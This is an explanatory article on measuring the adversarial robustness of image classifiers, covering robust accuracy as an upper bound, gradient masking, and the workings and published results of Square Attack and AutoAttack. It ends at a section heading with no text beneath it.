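# Square Attack and AutoAttack: how the choice of attack changes measured robust accuracy

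## What robust accuracy is and why an attack can only bound it

Square Attack and AutoAttack are two methods for testing how well an image classifier withstands small, deliberate changes to its input. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that a change almost invisible to a person can make an otherwise accurate classifier assign the wrong label. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, the last of which is Square Attack. Researchers use both methods to estimate a classifier's robust accuracy, and on some classifiers the two estimates differ by tens of percentage points.

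### From class scores to robust accuracy

For each image, a classifier with ten classes computes ten scores, or logits, one per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly.

A definition of robustness must also specify which changes to an image count. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually receive these values divided by 255. An l-infinity bound of ε (epsilon) lets each scaled value change by at most ε, independently of the others, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The images that satisfy both conditions form the l-infinity ball around the original. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, so each stored value may change by at most 8. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual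 ε is 4/255. Researchers choose bounds this small so that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball.

An adversarial example is an image inside the ball that the classifier labels wrongly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. One misclassified point anywhere in the ball therefore disqualifies an image. The ball includes the unaltered image, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as not robust, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

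### Why the exact figure is usually out of reach

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by at most 8/255, it can take up to 17 settings, so the ball contains up to 17^3072 images. That number has about 3,780 digits, so it is impossible to test every image.

A program could instead reason about the network's structure. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to finish in reasonable time as the network grows. A ReLU unit passes a positive input on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each unit therefore has two modes, and a checker may have to go through 2ⁿ combinations for n units, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations can be ruled out in practice, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Towards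 Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex still takes a few hours to check a single data point on a network of that size. They also proved that, when a perturbation is measured by the sum of all changes instead of the largest one, even finding a decent approximation of the smallest harmful perturbation is intractable in the worst case.

Particular networks can be easier to evaluate than worst-case results suggest. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the exact robust accuracy of several small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For every test image, their solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. One full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. Their results allow a comparison between the true robust accuracy and the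 estimates researchers normally have to rely on. At the very wide bound of 0.4, a network with a clean accuracy of 73.87% had a robust accuracy of 60.78% under a strong gradient attack, but the exact value was 51.02%. The best earlier certification method, which proves images safe but cannot settle every case, guaranteed only 37.51%. At a bound of 0.1, a network of the same design had a robust accuracy of 95.89% under attack, 94.18% by certificate and 95.62% exactly. The attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points at the bound of 0.1, but by almost ten points at 0.4.

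These networks had fewer than 5,000 ReLU units. Exact methods do not scale to the classifiers on today's leaderboards, and certified lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy unless the network was trained for certification. For these reasons, Croce and colleagues report only the results of attacks.

### Why a lower figure is a better one

If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the image is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because another search might succeed. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the robust ones plus an unknown number that the attack failed to break, so their share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If two attacks give 55% and 48% for the same classifier on the same images, robust accuracy is at most 48%, and the 55% result adds no further information about it.

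A small example shows how to combine attacks. Out of ten test images, a classifier labels the first nine correctly and gets image 10 wrong. Attack A makes it mislabel images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B makes it mislabel images 3, 4 and 5.

| Attack | Images broken | Images still correct | Robust accuracy (upper bound) | Attack success rate, over the nine correct images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
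| None | – | 1 to 9 | 90% (clean accuracy) | – |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4 to 9 | 60% | 33.3% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 to 9 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Worst case over A and B | 1 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 40% | 55.6% |

Each attack alone gives 60%, and so would their average, but five images have known adversarial examples and only four can possibly be robust. Attacks should therefore be combined image by image, counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Real attacks also break different images, though the pattern is less neat. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports results for one CIFAR-10 classifier on which the best single attack gave 31.19% and the worst case over all four attacks gave 29.35%.

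This bound is valid only if the attack's perturbations stay within the permitted size. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected an earlier version of their evaluation because of a bug in the attack code. The attack ran in stages, and the code applied the size limit at each stage relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Perturbations could therefore grow to ten times the permitted size, and the reported robust accuracy was too low. The corrected attack saves its adversarial examples to disk, and a separate script then checks them against the original data.

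The last column of the table holds the measure that papers on black-box attacks tend to prefer. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose label the attack manages to change. If the count covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with, the conversion is

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

For attack A this gives the correct robust accuracy, 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.6, or 60%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 66.7%. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, a study of black-box attacks on robust classifiers, point out that this shortcut is valid only when clean accuracy is 100%.

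Papers do not always say which images they counted when calculating an attack's success rate, and the choice can change the result a lot. Zhang and colleagues report a 52% success rate for AutoAttack on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. That rate is 100% minus the classifier's robust accuracy of 47.9%. But the classifier's clean accuracy was only 64.1%, so most of the images counted as successes were ones it already misclassified without an attack. Among the images it labelled correctly, the success rate would be about 25%.

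### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in the information they use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. Four kinds of attack matter for image classifiers.

A white-box attack can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which some measure of error changes as that value changes slightly. A score-based black-box attack can only submit inputs and read the resulting class scores, usually within a query budget, which limits the number of inputs it may submit per image. A decision-based attack sees only the winning label. A transfer attack builds its perturbation on a surrogate, another model to which the attacker has full access, and then applies it to the target, which may make the same mistake. Some recent attacks combine a surrogate with queries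 to the target. By 2018, careful evaluations were using all four kinds together. For example, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) did so and added attacks designed for its own model. AutoAttack contains three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, the score-based Square Attack.

The definition of robust accuracy does not depend on the attack. An adversarial example counts the same whether it was found using gradients, scores or a surrogate, so every kind of attack gives an upper bound on the same quantity. In principle, a white-box attacker can always do at least as well as a black-box one, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model and read its scores. But a particular white-box algorithm sometimes does worse because it relies on gradients that are useless for the search.

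### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most white-box attacks on l-infinity robustness descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose work made PGD the standard test, write one step as

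x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ).

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The attack uses only the sign of each slope. An l-infinity bound limits each pixel value separately, so there is no reason to move a value less because its slope is gentle. Each value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then moves any value that has left the ball back into it. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a value that keeps moving the same way reaches its limit after four steps.

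PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but very similar in height, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. In the exact results on MNIST, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 60.78% when the true figure was 51.02%. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest harmful perturbation was close to the bound, so that only a small part of the ball contained adversarial examples.

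The same formula supplies the most successful defense. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training first lets an attack perturb each image and then lowers the loss on the result:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed perturbations δ ].

In practice, adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, so its guarantee is only as good as PGD's search. Still, Zhang and colleagues write that defenses without a formal proof have all ended up broken, with the notable exception of adversarial training.

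### Gradient masking

An upper bound is nearly useless when the attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. The most common reason is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example, in which a staircase function placed in front of any network rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The images already had only that precision, so the network's answers barely change. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient of the whole model with respect to its input is now zero almost everywhere.

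Suppose an image consists of one value, 0.50, and the classifier errs once that value exceeds 0.53. With ε at 8/255, the attacker can raise the value to about 0.531, so an adversarial example exists. If the loss slopes steadily upward, PGD reaches the edge of the allowed range in four steps. If the loss is instead a staircase that is flat at 0.50, the gradient there is zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never moves. The attack then counts the image as robust, even though changing the value to 0.531 would change the label.

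Gradients can also vanish without a staircase. If a network's logits are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defense with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their gradient attack on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while the worst case over their four attacks gave 40.22%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made PGD far more effective.

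A loss can also be jagged, so that the gradient at a point may not show the direction in which the loss rises over a longer distance. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), found a version of this in networks trained against a one-step gradient attack. Training had curved the loss so sharply around each data point that a single step along the gradient did not fool the network, though a step in another direction still did. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), distinguish such learned masking from defenses whose design breaks the gradient, for instance by using operations that have no derivative.

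Randomness inside the model also produces spikes in the loss. Zhang and colleagues examined a defense that adds fresh noise to the image on every run, and their plots of its loss are full of local dips. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues lowered that to 11.3% by averaging gradients over many runs and building the perturbations on a version of the model without the component that masked its gradients. They tested only 100 images, but the gap of fifty points is too large to be explained by the small sample.

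A score-based search doesn't use gradients. It compares the scores at two points some distance apart, so it can work even when the scores change in steps, as long as the two points are on different steps. Noise in the scores can still make the comparison wrong.

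## How Square Attack searches without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) builds an attack entirely out of such comparisons. The attack is a form of random search, an optimisation method from 1963 that makes a random change, keeps it if the result improves, undoes it if not, and repeats. The random changes are squares of flat colour, and most of the attack's efficiency comes from that choice.

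### One run, step by step

The attack measures its progress with the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones:

L = f_y(x̂) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x̂).

Here x̂ is the current perturbed image, y its correct label and f_k the score of class k, so L is the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The classifier errs once L falls below zero, so Square Attack tries to lower L, whereas PGD tries to raise its own loss. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", the highest-scoring wrong class. The margin is 0.7. If a random change brings the scores to 1.9 and 1.5, the margin drops to 0.4 and the attack keeps the change. If the next change brings them to 2.0 and 1.4, the margin rises to 0.6 and the attack discards the change.

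For an l-infinity bound ε, a run goes as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each colour channel (red, green, blue) moves by +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Take a side length h from a fixed schedule and pick a random position where an h×h square fits inside the image.
3. Draw one random sign per colour channel, and add +2ε or −2ε to that channel throughout the square.
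4. Clip the result: move any value that has left the l-infinity ball, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Submit the image to the classifier. Keep the change only if the loss is lower than the best so far.
6. Stop if the classifier errs or the query budget is used up. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each pass uses one query. Step 3 adds or subtracts 2ε, twice the permitted change, but after clipping, each update either leaves a pixel value where it is or moves it to the opposite end of its permitted range. Take a pixel value of 0.50 with ε at 8/255, or about 0.031. The stripes have already moved it to 0.531 or 0.469. If it is at 0.531, adding 2ε gives 0.594, which the clipping returns to 0.531, while subtracting 2ε gives 0.469. The same holds near the limits of the colour scale, where a value that was originally 0.01 can range from 0 to 0.041 and either stays at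 one end or moves to the other.

Every pixel value therefore stays at one of its two extremes for the whole run. Each new square also erases the pattern beneath it, because a +2ε update leaves every value it covers in that channel at the upper extreme, wherever it was before. The attack in effect repaints patches of the perturbation in one of eight colours (two signs for each of three channels) and checks whether the margin shrinks. When a square covers a single pixel, one draw in eight repeats the colour already there and wastes a query.

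This helps in the staircase example of gradient masking, where PGD never left 0.50. Square Attack starts either at 0.531, where the classifier is already wrong, or at 0.469, where the first square with a positive sign moves it to 0.531. In a real image with thousands of values, the search still works only if changing one square changes the scores.

Restricting the search to extremes cuts the number of candidate perturbations for a CIFAR-10 image from 17^3072 to 2^3072, which still has 925 digits. The restriction is based on an observation shared by several black-box attacks, that successful l-infinity perturbations tend to use the full permitted change nearly everywhere. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked this on 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack and found that 70.43% of the perturbation values were exactly +ε or −ε. Most values are therefore extreme, but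 attacks that allow intermediate values often produce them. Some of the other 30% may be values that were cut short by the limits of the colour scale.

As a side effect of how it searches, Square Attack produces perturbations about as large as the bound allows. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares it with a general-purpose optimiser on 100 selected images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The optimiser found much smaller perturbations but failed on some ImageNet images, while Square Attack succeeded on all 300. The difference in perturbation size does not matter when measuring robust accuracy at a fixed ε.

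### The size of the squares

A parameter p sets the share of the image that a square covers. For an image of w×w pixels, the side length is

h = √(p · w²), rounded to the nearest whole number and never below 1.

With a budget of 10,000 iterations, the attack halves p at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1000, 2000, 4000, 6000 and 8000. For other budgets, Andriushchenko and colleagues scale this schedule in proportion. The user has to choose only the starting value of p. The table gives the side lengths for a 32×32 image and a starting value of 0.8. Its last column follows the code of Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, which adds one more halving at iteration 500.

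| Iterations | p | Side length, published schedule | Side length, Torchattacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 10 | 0.8 | 29 | 29 |
| to 50 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| to 200 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
| to 500 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| to 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| to 2,000 | 0.05 | 7 | 5 |
| to 4,000 | 0.025 | 5 | 4 |
| to 6,000 | 0.0125 | 4 | 3 |
| to 8,000 | 0.00625 | 3 | 2 |
| to 10,000 | 0.003125 | 2 | 1 |

The p column gives the published values; from iteration 500 on, the library uses half the listed value. The library's code also never places a square over the last row or column of the image, so only the starting stripes perturb those pixels. Small differences like these are one reason two reports of "Square Attack" on the same model may not agree exactly.

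Square Attack sets the coarse pattern with large squares and then refines it with smaller ones, much as a gradient method shortens its steps over time. The number of possible updates grows as the squares shrink. A square of side 29 fits into a 32×32 image at only 16 positions, so with eight colours there are 128 possible updates. At side 2 there are 961 positions and 7,688 updates, so the final 2,000 iterations can try at most about a quarter of them.

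The starting value hardly matters on an undefended ImageNet network. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 0.0125 to 0.4, and the attack needed fewer than 140 queries on average with each. The schedule has more influence on adversarially trained networks. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the original schedule with the one in AutoAttack, which starts at 0.8 and runs for 5,000 queries but keeps the halving points of a 10,000-query run, so the last two halvings never happen. On one CIFAR-10 model at 5,000 queries, the original schedule gave a robust accuracy of 50.8% and AutoAttack's gave 53.6%. On an ImageNet model, the original gave 40.3% and AutoAttack's gave 39.0%, but the uncertainty there was about as large as the difference.

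### Why squares of one colour

The argument for using squares is based on how convolutional networks process an image. Their first layer slides small filters across it. A 3×3 filter multiplies the nine values beneath it by nine weights and adds up the results. An attacker who cannot see the weights does not know which changes would add up and which would cancel. But the output can change by the largest possible amount only if all nine values change, so the attacker benefits from altering regions that contain as many complete 3×3 windows as possible.

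Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square contains the most convolutional filter windows, or the shape closest to a square if the number doesn't permit one. With 36 pixels, a 6×6 square contains 16 complete 3×3 windows, a 4×9 rectangle contains 14 and a 3×12 rectangle contains 10. If the 36 pixels are scattered across the image, they usually contain none. The proof concerns the largest possible change in the first layer. It doesn't establish that the class scores move in the attacker's favour, so the case for squares depends mostly on experiment.

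A separate reason for giving each channel a single sign is that, in many networks, the gradient has the same sign over patches of neighbouring pixels. Suppose the loss slopes equally in all 100 values of one channel in a 10×10 square, so that moving each value changes the loss by one unit. Moving them all the same way changes the loss by 100 units, while moving each in a random direction typically changes it by around 10 because most of the effects cancel.

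To measure what each choice contributes, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one or two at a time. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, with no defense. The test used 1,000 images, a perturbation bound of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Shape of the update | Signs | Starting perturbation | Average queries | Median queries |
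| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scattered pixels | independent for every value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent for every value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
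| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a patch makes the biggest difference, cutting the average from 339 to 73 queries when each channel has one sign. The patch's shape matters less, since random rectangles of the same average area need only 20 more queries than squares. Using one sign per channel cuts the average for squares from 153 to 73, but forcing all three channels to share a sign loses much of that gain. The stripes mainly help on easy images, cutting the median from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73. Ten runs with different random seeds gave an average of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

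Every variant in the table eventually found an adversarial example for every image, so the experiment measures how fast the variants are on an easy target. It can't show which of them would find adversarial examples that the others miss on a robust model.

### Speed compared with earlier attacks

When Square Attack appeared, the main complaint about score-based attacks was that they needed too many queries. Square Attack's strongest competitor was SignHunter, which tries to find the sign of the gradient for progressively smaller sections of the image. An older method, Bandits, estimates the gradient itself from small differences between scores. In the comparison published in 2020, all three attacked the same kind of undefended ImageNet networks with a bound of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives each attack's average number of queries, with its failure rate in brackets.

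| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On average, SignHunter needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. The averages include only successful attacks, which lowers the figure for an attack that fails on the hardest images, so the real gap is probably a little wider. On VGG-16-BN, the median for Square Attack was a single query, so the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found a bug in the code for the Bandits baseline that affected the choice of test images. After they fixed it, the failure rate on VGG-16-BN was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original Bandits paper.

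These were easy targets, though, and a bound of 0.05 is about three times the 4/255 now usual on ImageNet. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) reran the attacks at 4/255 on 19 ImageNet models, nearly all trained to be robust. With 100 queries, SignHunter did better than Square Attack on all 19. On one robust ResNet-50, it left 41.98% of images misclassified, compared with 40.42% for Square Attack. With 1,000 queries on the same model, Square Attack reached 46.70% and SignHunter 44.06%, but the Parsimonious attack reached 46.96%. The Parsimonious attack was also slightly ahead of Square Attack on most of the other robust models, so Square Attack's clear lead in 2020 does not hold on robust models at these query budgets.

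The original paper also extends Square Attack to targeted attacks and to the l2 bound. A targeted attack must make the classifier choose one particular wrong class. The margin loss worked poorly for this, perhaps because the highest-scoring other class keeps changing and successive updates undo each other, so the targeted version uses cross-entropy. It needed 4,584 queries on average on Inception v3, against 6,662 for the next best method. The l2 bound limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. Each update therefore removes the perturbation from one window and uses the freed amount to make a larger change in another. The l2 version failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3, a lower rate than its competitors but far above the 0.3% of the l-infinity version.

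### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result, but it applies to a variant of the attack and not to the final version. It concerns random search on a smooth loss g with no limit on the perturbation. If the random updates δ average out to zero and meet two further conditions, then the smallest expected gradient along the way shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The first condition limits the average size of the updates. The second requires them to have some overlap with every possible direction v:

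E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ constant · ‖v‖.

The final version violates the second condition. For example, with squares of side 2, the gradient could alternate like a chessboard, with +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row. Square Attack changes all four values in a channel by the same amount, so their effects cancel exactly, wherever the square lands and whichever sign the change has. To a first approximation, the search therefore cannot detect this direction, even though the loss slopes steeply along it.

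The proof does apply if every pixel value in the square gets its own random sign and squares may wrap around the edge of the image. In the ablation, squares with independent signs needed 153 queries on average, about twice as many as the final version, which is the one researchers use. Their median was 15 queries, lower than SignHunter's 39, but SignHunter had the lower average, 129.

Even for the variant, the proof guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the classifier may still classify that point correctly. The proof also leaves out the clipping and assumes a smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

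### Later changes to the search

Researchers have since tried to replace nearly every part of Square Attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed by hand. Meta Square Attack, by Yatsura and colleagues, replaces the schedule with two very small neural networks. These choose the size and colour of the next square based on the number of queries already used and how often recent squares lowered the loss. Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients they could compute, then used them unchanged on 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models, where the attack used only the models' scores.

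Compared with the better of the two hand-made schedules in each case, the learned controllers lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.29 percentage points at 500 queries, 3.87 at 1,000, 1.63 at 2,500 and 0.38 at 5,000. On one model, they did 0.1 points worse at 5,000 queries. The learned schedule shrinks the squares more slowly while large ones are still succeeding, and the colour network picks black and white more often than the other six colours. The controllers are useful to an attacker with few queries. At the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows, they gain little on average over the better hand-made schedule, though the gain over AutoAttack's own schedule can be larger. On the CIFAR-10 model mentioned above, they lowered robust accuracy to 49.8%, compared with 53.6% for AutoAttack's schedule.

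Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, point out that Square Attack is an instance of the simplest evolution strategy, which tests one random challenger against the current solution in each round. They kept the squares but replaced this search with a group of candidates that drift towards a weighted average, in which better candidates count for more. When this method searched over the positions and sizes of 50 squares, it failed on 20.9% of ImageNet images on Inception v3. When they instead made its random noise out of squares and adjusted some settings, failures fell to 1.2%. This version needed 226.8 queries on average, compared with 197 for the original Square Attack, and it also needed more queries on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN. The kind of random change seems to matter more here than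 the rule for combining candidates.

Oe and colleagues got a measurable gain by replacing squares with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so that the regions follow the contents of the picture. Their Superpixel Attack starts with +ε everywhere and flips the sign of the perturbation in one region and one colour channel at a time. Once it has tried every region, it divides the image again into up to four times as many regions. Square Attack, by contrast, picks each position without regard to earlier ones, so it may return to one part of the image while neglecting another.

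Over the 19 ImageNet models, Superpixel Attack raised the success rate by an average of 2.10 percentage points at 1,000 queries and 1.65 at 100, compared with the best of four older attacks on each model. Oe and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including those the model got wrong before the attack, so each point gained lowers the measured robust accuracy by one point. Superpixel Attack did worse only on an undefended ResNet-50 at 100 queries, where SignHunter beat it by about 2.5 points. The comparison used a single random seed, but the gain appeared on nearly every model. Its source is less clear because both the regions and the order of the search changed. In a separate test on one ResNet-18 with the order held fixed, compact regions of even colour worked best, so the regions probably account for some of the gain. It is unclear whether the gain would last at 5,000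 queries, since the advantage of the learned schedule faded quickly.

GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, changes one pixel at a time instead of a region, trying all eight colours and keeping the best. A single pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and would take about 400,000 on a 224×224 ImageNet image. For that reason, it uses the gradients of a surrogate model, which Square Attack does not need, to decide which pixels to try first.

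Wang and colleagues argue that an attack that changes whole regions can reach only some of the possible perturbations, so even unlimited queries would not guarantee finding the best one. Whether this applies to Square Attack depends on the size of its smallest square. If the side length never falls below 2, the last square the attack accepts always leaves a 2×2 block with one sign per channel, so the attack cannot produce a full chessboard pattern. In the Torchattacks version, the squares on a 32×32 image eventually shrink to single pixels, which can produce almost any pattern. The search is then limited because it accepts only changes that lower the loss immediately. GreedyPixel has the same limitation, so it guarantees only that no change to a single pixel would improve the result.

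## How AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with Square Attack

Researchers who test their own defenses often choose poor settings for the attack. PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice of any of these makes a classifier look more robust than it is. To avoid this, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons and fixes all their settings in advance. The user supplies only the classifier, the test images and the bound ε. In 2020, they ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without adapting it to any of them. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13.

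The standard version runs the attacks in this order:

| Attack | Access it needs | What it searches for | Budget per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD-CE | gradients | a point within ε that raises the cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| APGD-T | gradients | a point within ε where a chosen wrong class beats the correct one | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB-T | gradients | the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
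| Square Attack | class scores | a point within ε where the margin falls below zero | 5,000 queries |

Three of the four attacks need gradients, so AutoAttack is a white-box test, and describing it as a black-box method is wrong. People may make this mistake because the user supplies a function that turns images into logits, which looks like black-box access. But APGD and FAB-T differentiate that function, so the whole network must run inside the same program. Someone who can only send images to a remote service and read the scores could use the package's Square Attack, but not the full AutoAttack.

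### APGD: a step size that adapts

Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with a step size that changes during the run. With a fixed step size, PGD can overshoot a peak of the loss if the steps are too long, or get stuck at a nearby low peak if they are too short. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so an attack that runs for many steps is not necessarily strong.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range that each pixel value may occupy. Its first step therefore takes every value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, which is also where Square Attack keeps its values. From the second step on, APGD adds momentum, so that each move retains part of the previous one:

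z = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

Here η is the current step size, Π again moves values outside the ball back into it, and z is the point where ordinary PGD would go next. Suppose a stored pixel value has just risen by 4, and the gradient step would now lower it by 8. APGD lowers it by only 5, because 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5. This reduces the swings that long steps would cause early in the run.

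At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. For example, if the best loss so far is 1.3, the loss might repeatedly rise from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, then fall back to 1.0, over 16 steps. Twelve of the 16 steps raise the loss, exactly 75%, so the first condition does not apply. But the best loss is still 1.3, so the second condition applies if the step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint.

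Whenever APGD halves the step size, it continues from the best point found so far. Shorter steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to take them around the most promising point.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. The table gives the resulting checkpoints for 100 steps. The last column assumes that ε = 8/255 and that the step size starts at 16/255 and halves at every checkpoint.

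| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rising steps needed to avoid condition 1 | Step size afterwards, in units of 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

With 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are ten times as far apart as with 100, so APGD spends longer exploring with large steps. On four classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but eventually reached higher values. PGD's loss stayed below APGD's at every fixed step size Croce and Hein tried.

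A broader test on 43 classifiers trained for l-infinity robustness compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, each at three step sizes. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives average robust accuracy for APGD and for the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. The margin loss here is Square Attack's margin loss with the sign reversed.

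| Loss | PGD | APGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adapting the step size lowers average robust accuracy by one to two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowers it by four to five and a half. Both effects vary widely between models. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, APGD gave 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR, and a few cases like this account for much of the average drop from changing the loss. With cross-entropy, APGD beat all six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such long steps acts as a kind of informed random search.

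### Why AutoAttack adds a second loss

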